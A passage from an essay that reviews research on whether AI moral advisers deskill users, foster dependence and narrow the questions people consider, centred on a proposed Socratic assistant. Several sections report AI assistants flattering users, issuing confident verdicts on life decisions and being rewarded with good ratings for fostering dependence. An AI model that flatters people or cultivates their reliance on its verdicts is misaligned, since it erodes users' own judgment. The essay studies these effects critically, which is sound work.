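The most useful comparison for Lara's prediction comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practise with an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints written with teachers' help, or no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

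So a more Socratic design removed most of the harm, but it did not make students any better at solving problems alone, even though they did much better while they had help. Lara expects the assistant to make its users more capable even when they are not using it, so avoiding harm is not enough for his proposal. The trial was short, though, and students might gain more from hints over several years.

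Evidence about writing is thinner. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Only 18 returned for a final session, in which the ChatGPT group wrote without it and the unaided group wrote with it. With so few people, the differences between the two groups are weak evidence about whether anyone had lost the ability to write.

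Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 found different effects. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found that the Khan Academy learning platform with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar without the tutor, which students seldom used. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

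These trials differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Still, the best result came where teachers led the sessions, and the graduate has no teacher supervising. The Tennessee result shows that people may not use a tool for practice even when they have it. Boyd compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take its rider farther or let the rider coast. On this evidence, whether people learn depends heavily on how much of the work they do themselves, and many leave much of it to the AI.

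### How far this carries over to moral judgment

The bowel examinations are the closest match to moral perception, since both require noticing something easy to miss. But doctors look for growths only at work, while the graduate makes moral judgments all day, mostly without the assistant. An hour a week of AI-assisted reflection would therefore replace very little of her practice. The danger would be much greater if she wore an earpiece that commented on every conversation.

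The programming and mathematics studies are more relevant to someone learning to make a new kind of judgment. In her first year at the firm, the graduate must learn what she owes a client who is lying to her. If she asks the assistant for the answer each time, she may learn less, like the developers who had the AI write their code. But she may learn as much as she would have without it if she asks it to explain why lawyers disagree.

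The largest difference between moral skill and a skill like algebra is feedback. Students soon find out that an algebra answer is wrong, but someone who treats a friend badly may not realize it for ten years, if ever. This makes moral skill harder to build, and people could lose some of it without anyone noticing. An assistant that asks questions and catches an inconsistency straight away may give them feedback they would not otherwise get. The evidence from other skills therefore makes moral deskilling plausible, particularly for people who ask for answers, but gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

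*Who's in Charge?*, the study of how AI can disempower its users, accepts that losing a skill sometimes doesn't matter if a reliable tool replaces it. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation system is no less empowered. According to the study, deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on their values.

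Moral judgment is that kind of skill, but its results are harder to check than those of navigation. A driver can see whether she has reached the right town, but the graduate can only check whether the assistant has led her to the right values by using the same judgment she has let decline.

### What people ask AI to decide

Researchers can study dependence on an assistant by looking at what people ask it for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat language models as authorities on personal questions that have no agreed answer. It divided requests into four tasks and, for each task, distinguished "oracle" requests, which ask the AI for the judgment itself, from requests for help in reaching one.

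| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why do I care so much about prestige?" | "What are some reasons people care about prestige?" |
| Judging what is right | "Is it selfish to take this job?" | "How might different people see my taking this job?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Which job should I take?" | "How could I compare these two jobs?" |
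| Expressing oneself | "Write to my parents and say I'm turning the firm down." | "Here's my letter to my parents. Make it warmer." |

An AI sorted about 68,000 messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Most were not personal questions. Among those that were, oracle requests made up a little under half of the messages from people who wanted to choose an action, and more than 90% of those from people who wanted to understand someone or judge what was right.

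The 90% figure may partly reflect how people normally talk. Someone puzzled by a text message usually asks a friend what it means rather than asking for several possible interpretations, and a good friend may answer with a question. The classification depends on how the user phrases the request, so "Why do I care so much about prestige?" counts as an oracle request even if the assistant replies by asking when the user began to care about it.

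The more revealing data came from 52 Americans who uploaded their own chat histories, about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, so the participants were not typical users. The odds that a given person's personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests did not grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. But the total number of messages roughly doubled each year, so people were making far more oracle requests than before.

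Participants often misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked their uses, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. When an oracle role was among someone's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. Some may have understood the categories differently from the AI that classified their uses, but nearly all participants accepted the analysis, and two-thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

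This is a problem for surveys that ask people how dependent they are, such as Rainie and Anderson's. If people generally underestimate how often they ask AI to decide, the true level of dependence could be higher than reported. It could also be lower, because people who ask often may still be able to decide without AI.

People seem to ask AI for verdicts more readily than they ask one another. In an experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or another participant, though the partner was always an AI. They asked for a verdict (an "oracle request") in 20% of their messages to the partner labelled as an AI and 11.1% of their messages to the one labelled as human. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the AI posing as a human also wrote differently.

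The assistant's behaviour matters too. Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 95,000 messages from a three-week trial of flattering, challenging and balanced AIs. Oracle requests made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging AI, 5.4% to the flattering one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Contradicting people evidently doesn't stop them from asking for verdicts. This may be because an AI that keeps disagreeing is also giving verdicts, which encourages users to ask for more. The trial did not include a Socratic assistant, which is supposed to question people without giving its own answer.

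This evidence shows only what people ask, not what they do next, and an oracle request can still be the start of reflection. The graduate might type "Which job should I take?", read "the firm", feel disappointed, and realise that she wanted the clinic. Cheng and colleagues discuss research suggesting that people's reactions to a coin toss reveal what they already preferred, and think that traditional oracles helped people similarly. A chatbot is less suited to this than a coin, because it gives fluent reasons for its answer and may have inferred which answer she was hoping for.

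### Signs that people hand over their values

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring the effects of the answers. Its four authors, two of them at Anthropic, used AI to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

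For values, the potential arises when a user hands moral judgments to the AI. It is mild when a user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates and gets a blunt verdict. It is severe when a user tells the AI that they trust its judgment above their own across several areas of life. In one example from the labelling rules, which is close to the graduate's situation, a user wants to study art, their parents want them to study engineering, and the AI replies that the parents are right and the user should listen to them. This single exchange counts as moderate because the AI was so certain about such a large decision.

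The study's rules exempt helping people clarify their values through questions, so an assistant that did what Lara proposes would not count as distorting anyone's values. They also exempt an AI that merely validates judgments the user has already expressed. If the graduate said that prestige was worth any sacrifice and Claude warmly agreed, this would not count as value distortion. That is a reasonable way to separate the AI's values from the user's, but it misses one way flattery could entrench a value she has never examined.

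Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value distortion. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 a day. Milder cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where the graduate's questions would probably fall. About 8% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs and actions that the AI had largely scripted.

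In the study's conversations with moderate or severe potential for value distortion, users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict and rarely argued with it. The study found no case in which someone's values had demonstrably been distorted, but it could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone who had not yet noticed that their values had changed.

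In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to answer the question themselves. According to the paper, the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, as well as short-term satisfaction. Either way, a company that trained its models only to earn good ratings would have little reason to discourage dependence.

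The study rated dependence separately. In the most severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, which the study illustrates with phrases such as "should I shower or eat first". In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's human support seemed to have collapsed. Some of these people may have drifted away from friends because they had Claude. Others may have turned to Claude because they had nobody else, and taking it away would not restore their judgment or their friendships.

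### Is it wrong to rely on a good adviser?

People have long relied on one another for moral advice. A novice nun defers to her superior, and many married people talk to their spouse before making up their minds. If the graduate's aunt has given her sound advice for twenty years, following it doesn't make her any less herself. *Who's in Charge?* agrees that deference is disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

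This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks dependence is always bad. It is a weaker defence of depending on today's assistants, because people have reasons to trust a good adviser that may not apply to a chatbot. The graduate has seen how her aunt's advice turned out, and her aunt will have to face her if it goes wrong. Doctors have great power over patients who can't check what they say, so the profession trains them in ethics and emphasises patients' autonomy. AI companies have begun to publish similar principles, but the graduate has much less evidence that an assistant follows them.

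Human advisers are also sometimes unavailable, which gives the people who rely on them some practice at deciding alone. If the aunt is asleep or on holiday, the graduate has to make the decision herself. The assistant's constant availability is a large part of its appeal, but it could let her go for years without making a hard decision by herself.

Dependence may also affect a person's confidence. Lara holds that autonomy requires the ability to reflect on one's values and enough confidence and resolve to act on them. One of the people who donated their chat histories explained their oracle requests by saying "I doubt myself a LOT". An assistant might relieve this doubt each time it came up and so leave the person no more confident than before. The graduate could have excellent judgment and still not trust it. But if she worked through a few hard decisions with the assistant and they turned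 out well, she might trust herself more.

### Tools that step back

Developers could design an assistant to do less as its user becomes more capable. Journaling apps already differ in how much of the reflection they take over. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them. Day One mostly leaves users to write, with optional templates. Rosebud offers optional prompts. Mindsera summarises entries automatically and may tell users that their state of mind is "25% stress and 75% frustration".

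Kim and colleagues argue, plausibly, that too much automation can erode people's ability to interpret their own experience. If the graduate reads that she is three-quarters frustrated before she has decided what she feels, she may stop looking for a better word. But the study only asked 20 users of such apps about their preferences and did not measure whether anyone's ability had declined. The answers show that people can want to direct their own reflection and still like features that do part of it for them. Sixteen wanted to start the reflection themselves, always or mostly, and 13 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Yet 15 found it helpful for AI to condense their entries, and all 20 found it helpful for AI to expand them with prompts or interpretations.

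Kim and colleagues propose that an AI should give more support when someone is struggling and step back when she would rather think alone. Their respondents wanted more guidance when sad or anxious than when joyful. One person who donated their chat history reported letting AI make decisions during stressful periods and wanting to work things out alone once life returned to normal.

Building skill also requires what teachers call fading, in which the teacher gives a lot of help at first and removes it as the learner improves. In the first month, the graduate's assistant might ask all the questions. By the third, it could ask her to guess what it was about to ask. By the sixth, she might have to bring her own list of questions, and the assistant would mention only what she had left out. This would train her to raise questions as well as answer them, and ordinary Socratic questioning may neglect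 the raising. Having her occasionally make a decision without help would show whether the fading was working.

Developers can get a model to give fewer verdicts without much technical difficulty. Cheng and colleagues found that language models gave fewer outright verdicts when the prompt included a note that the user wanted to work things out for themselves. When the models had to guess what the user wanted, the three commercial ones assumed it was a fast answer about half the time. The team also retrained four smaller models to give fewer verdicts. When 198 people compared some of the retrained models' answers with the original models' answers, they chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. When asked instead which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's answer 53% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

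A company that made its assistant leave more of the judgment to users would therefore give them something they like slightly less and teach them to need it less often. Some users might welcome this anyway. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 22 said they would rather an AI leaned towards helping them reach their own conclusions, and only 6 preferred to be told what to do. The rest wanted a balance. After seeing how often they had asked for verdicts, 19 said they intended to ask for them less. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did.

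## When one assistant chooses everyone's questions

The graduate could keep her moral skill, depend on nobody, and still reflect on the same few questions as everyone else who uses her assistant. The assistant chooses what she thinks about by choosing the questions. If it never asks how often she would see her parents while working seventy hours a week, she may not consider it.

Researchers who study the news media call this agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that the press may fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI text suggestions, describes a similar effect. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the AI had shown them. Unlike that AI, which favoured one opinion, a Socratic assistant isn't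 supposed to favour any, but it still has to ask about some things and leave others out.

Human questioners have the same influence on a smaller scale. Koralus accepts that a good philosophy tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores, even though the tutor isn't trying to convince anyone. But a tutor teaches a few dozen students a year, most of whom have other tutors too, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users.

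### Answers, directions and questions

People who use the same assistant could become more alike in their answers, in the direction their values move, or in the questions they consider, but these don't have to happen together. Rahman and colleagues found that conversations with AI moved people's values in a common direction without making their advice detectably more alike. A thousand graduates might all choose the legal aid clinic after thinking about quite different things. If they all considered whose respect they want, they might still give different answers, which would look like independent thinking.

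Suppose twelve questions bear on a choice of career, but a conversation has room for only four. Two graduates each talk to a different person, who picks four questions at random. Each question one graduate hears has a one-in-three chance of being among the other's four, so on average they share 4 × 1/3, or about 1.33 questions. If both instead use an assistant that always picks the same four, they share all four, and the assistant never asks anyone the other eight.

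Neither graduate would notice a loss, because each has considered four questions, perhaps equally well. Now suppose that one of the twelve questions, equally likely to be any of them, would change a graduate's mind. A random questioner and the assistant each have a one-in-three chance of asking it. Suppose she then discusses the questions she was asked with two friends. If all three had random questioners, the chance that at least one of them heard the question she needed is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If all three used the assistant, the chance is still one in three.

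The assistant could even be the better choice for each person. If its developer picked the four questions that matter to the most people, those might include the crucial question for half of all graduates. Each graduate, not knowing which half she was in, would then have a 50% chance of hearing hers, and could sensibly prefer the assistant to a random questioner. But the other half would never hear theirs, however often they came back, and their friends couldn't help because they would have heard the same four questions.

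People don't pick questions at random. The graduate's parents, aunt and tutor share a culture, and all of them would probably ask about money. A real assistant also doesn't ask everyone exactly the same questions, since it responds to what each user types. The table compares some less extreme cases, still with twelve questions and room for four.

| Who asks | Questions two people share, on average | Questions that nobody in a group of ten hears, on average |
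|---|---|---|
| Different people, all picking at random | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Different people who all ask the same two and pick two more at random | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| An assistant that asks everyone the same three and picks one more at random | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| An assistant that asks everyone the same four | 4 | 8 |

With more realistic assumptions, the gap in variety between people's questions and AI's shrinks. It could reverse, because an assistant that picked questions at random would offer more variety than a family that always asks about money. Whether AI narrows the range of questions therefore depends on how varied assistants' and people's questions actually are.

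### How similar AI answers are

Most of the evidence concerns assistants' answers rather than their questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

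These scores are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two responses to the same request will be similar because they share a topic. Even pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues had no human responses to compare with, and those might converge too, since people have long compared time to a river.

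In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. They gave 23 models 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that several human volunteers had already answered. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for answers from two different models and 0.86 for two answers from the same model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

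The single-model figure is the most relevant to the graduate's year group, since classmates who would otherwise have talked to different people may all consult the same assistant. But it probably overstates the similarity they would encounter, because Davey and colleagues sent the model an identical prompt each time, while her classmates would each describe their own situation.

An AI can also seem to offer a broader view than a person would while narrowing the range of views in a group. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical AI answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, yet the AI answers were more alike than the human ones. The graduate sees only her own conversation, so she might reasonably conclude that the AI had widened her view. She would have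 to read her classmates' conversations to learn that it had widened their views in the same way.

### Which values AI models mention

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the values that people and language models cite when they judge everyday behaviour. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, collected the same number of judgments from models as from Reddit users, and sorted the reasons into 60 values. The models' ten most-cited values made up 82% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's. The gap in variety was widest when people disagreed about a dilemma, because they cited a richer mix of values while models kept to a limited set. People are also most likely to want help with dilemmas like these.

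Nine of the top ten values were the same for both groups, so the models mostly exaggerated what was already common on the forum. The human judgments all came from that one English-language forum, so the study can't show how far the models differ from people in, say, Lagos or Jakarta. The difference there may be larger if models favour Western values, as Rahman and colleagues suspect.

Russo and colleagues studied verdicts rather than questions, but a model whose moral reasoning relies mainly on autonomy would presumably ask the graduate what she wants more often than who is counting on her. She might not see this as a bias, since she came to find out what she wants. A classmate whose parents sold their house to pay for law school might feel that the parents deserve a say, and that the assistant had assumed otherwise before the conversation began.

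### Which questions AI models ask

No study appears to have compared the questions that assistants and human listeners ask the same people about their values. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of conversation, or from tasks in which models write questions on request.

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, classified the assistant's questions in four public collections of chatbot conversations. Between 17% and 28% invited the user to explore something, while most of the others clarified the task or kept the conversation going. Questions that asked users to examine their assumptions or take someone else's perspective were rare even among the exploratory ones. Most of the models are now old, and in one collection people wrote the assistant's replies. The study counted types of question, so it doesn't show whether different users were asked the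 same ones.

Teaching is a closer comparison, because teachers use maths problems and essay comments to direct what students think about. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared material from six models with material written by people, including comments on student essays by 61 experienced teachers. About 48% of the teachers' comments were about mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 73% of the models'. Instructing the models to produce a varied set mostly changed the wording rather than the kind of thinking students had to do. A Socratic assistant with the same weakness might keep rewording the question of what matters most to the graduate instead of asking her different kinds of questions.

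Models can rely on stock questions even when their task is to challenge an argument. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), half of the questions from two of the models followed a few templates. But different models don't always produce the same questions. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) had models write the questions that a structured catalogue of knowledge should be able to answer. Some pairs of models produced largely equivalent questions, but most pairs had none in common.

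Models seem to know of more considerations than they ordinarily raise. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should include. When three leading models wrote their own lists for 100 of these dilemmas, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, but their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas covered only 68% to 72%. In a wider comparison of 11 models, points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. In the invented example, the model could list all twelve questions if asked, but would still raise only a few in an ordinary conversation.

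The best evidence against the worry comes from an experiment on creativity. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and randomly assigned most of them to refine their ideas with an AI. The ideas improved but became more alike when the AI rewrote them. They also improved when it only asked reflective questions, and they stayed at least as varied as before. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these findings.

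This is encouraging for Lara's SocrAI, which also starts from the user's own proposal and responds with questions. But Maier and colleagues measured variety in people's answers, and participants could have answered differently while considering much the same questions. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the loss in the invented example. The experiment also lasted only one session. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that researchers have yet to track how people's reasoning changes over years of relying on these systems.

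### Is asking for reasons neutral?

Lara partly answers this problem. He agrees that users' values would not be their own if the designer's values had heavily directed the conversation. SocrAI would therefore apply only procedural criteria, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for evidence, and would have no moral principles about what to value. He describes these criteria as "minimal and open rationality". If they favour nobody's values, it matters less that every user faces the same criteria.

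The criteria are neutral between many conclusions. The graduate can choose the firm or the clinic and give clear, consistent reasons for either. But the criteria are less neutral between ways of holding a value, because they favour people who can put their reasons into words.

Loyalty is one example. Suppose the graduate turns down a job abroad because her brother is ill, and the assistant asks why his illness matters more than that of a stranger her salary could help. Most people would consider "Because he's my brother" a complete answer, and looking for a principle behind it may even seem disloyal. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he has to reason that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations.

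Other people learn a value by practising it. Someone who has kept the Sabbath since childhood may understand its purpose only through keeping it, and be unable to explain it. If she explains it poorly, the assistant may mistake the poor explanation for a confused value. A classmate who took up meditation last month after reading a persuasive book could easily pass the same questioning.

Revelation raises a different difficulty, because a believer may hold that human reason has no right to overrule God's commands. SocrAI's test of factual support causes no trouble for a command to be generous, but it might if the believer's reason for obeying is that a particular event happened. The assistant would then be treating ordinary evidence as the higher authority, which is part of what the believer disputes.

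This objection is easy to overstate. Rabbis, Islamic jurists and Catholic theologians have argued about consistency for centuries, often more rigorously than the average law graduate. Some members of traditions based on loyalty also criticize those traditions, and may welcome an assistant that asks why daughters owe more than sons. An assistant that accepted every appeal to custom also couldn't help the graduate examine her love of prestige, because that love is customary among her classmates.

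Lara's criteria also allow a gentler approach. When the assistant asks "Is this your last reason?", the user can say yes. If the assistant then moved on, the user could keep loyalty as a final reason as easily as a theory. But two of SocrAI's other functions are harder to defend as neutral. It tells users what the main ethical theories imply, so someone must decide which theories count as the main ones. It also warns users whose views are far from common sense or the law, both of which differ between countries.

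Developers could test for this bias by writing pairs of conversations in which two users hold the same value equally firmly, one because of its consequences and the other because of loyalty or faith, and counting how often the assistant challenges each. A large gap would matter little if only a few people used the assistant, but if millions did, values that people hold through practice or loyalty would face more pressure in every conversation than values that are easy to argue for.

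### Several mentors

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose replacing the single Socratic assistant with several AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition and arguing from its own point of view. They reject the idea of an AI oracle because people are still working out much of the knowledge it would need. Mentors who disagree would preserve a variety of views and keep users doing the moral thinking.

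A Stoic mentor might ask the graduate how much of her reputation is under her control. A Confucian mentor might ask what she owes her parents and whether the job would help or hinder her in providing it. Neither would have to pretend to be neutral. Because she would know each mentor's point of view, she could allow for it, as she does for her aunt's grudge against the profession.

The mentors could all ask the same few questions in different vocabularies if a developer built them from one language model. Tan and colleagues further trained two small models on examples written by teachers, and this too mostly produced superficial variety. Larger models might do better, but a developer would need to check by comparing the mentors' questions with those that members of each tradition ask.

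Someone also has to decide which traditions get a mentor and who represents them. Confucians disagree with one another, and a model trained on Confucian texts would learn more from scholars than from families. The graduate would then have to weigh the mentors' questions herself. *AI as IA* (2025) considers whether people who consult several AI advisors might ask a moral advisor to help them balance the results. If they did, one system would again set the agenda.

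### Questions from communities

Koralus would take the questions from inquiry complexes, which are sets of questions that communities of inquirers have come to think matter, instead of letting a model choose them. He observes that philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree about which questions good work has to consider. He wants users to be able to adopt the inquiry complexes of communities they wish to join, and to choose among competing ones in a marketplace.

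HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes Inquiry Chat, a first prototype from Koralus's group at Oxford. It uses "inquiry shards", which are parts of an inquiry complex. A coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software) builds a shard from a text by arranging the text's questions in a network, with background material for each. An AI then takes the user through the questions by text or voice and tracks progress towards erotetic equilibrium. The software is open source and includes instructions for making new shards.

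Its main advantage is that users and researchers can inspect the questions. In the invented example, the graduate could see all twelve and notice which eight the assistant had skipped. Two communities could compare their lists, and researchers could count the overlap instead of inferring it from thousands of transcripts.

So far, though, the prototype includes only two shards, both from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought people should question custom, so his book is not a neutral place to start. Other texts will provide other questions, but communities that pass on their values through ritual or example may have no suitable text. The software also measures robustness only against the questions in the shard, so a user could answer all of them without seeing one that would have changed her mind.

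Communities can have blind spots too. Corporate lawyers might agree that a serious view of a legal career must consider training, pay and the route to partnership, but leave out whom the work harms. If the graduate adopts the inquiry complex of the profession she wants to join, she will hear the questions her classmates and the recruiters already ask. Everyone else who adopts it will hear the same questions, so a popular complex could make people's questions as uniform as a popular assistant could.

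### Choosing a questioner

A marketplace would let the graduate choose her own questioner, so no single company would choose for her. But she may choose one that confirms what she already thinks. An assistant advertised to ambitious professionals would probably appeal to her more than one designed by tenants' rights campaigners. People also tend to prefer flattering AIs, and Borah and colleagues found that people usually preferred getting a direct answer over being asked any kind of question.

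Free choice could also produce variety across the country but not among friends. Suppose three assistants each ask a different four of the twelve questions, so the country as a whole hears all twelve. If the graduate and her friends all pick the same assistant because they have similar tastes, they hear only four, and comparing notes is as useless as it was when there was only one assistant. She would gain more by asking someone who disagrees with her to choose her second questioner.

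Randomness would be easy to add to any of these designs. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, for example by asking the model to avoid the most predictable response, made the most common idea less dominant but did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. A developer could have people and several models write a long list of questions in advance, so that variety would not depend on the model's spontaneity. The assistant could ask the three that help most people, draw a fourth at random, and show the user the rest at the end.

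The random question would often help the graduate less than the fourth-best one, so a company competing for satisfied users has some reason to leave the random one out. She might also close the app without reading the rest of the list. The list would still need additions from people who reflect in other ways, because regular users would mostly have been thinking about the questions already on it.
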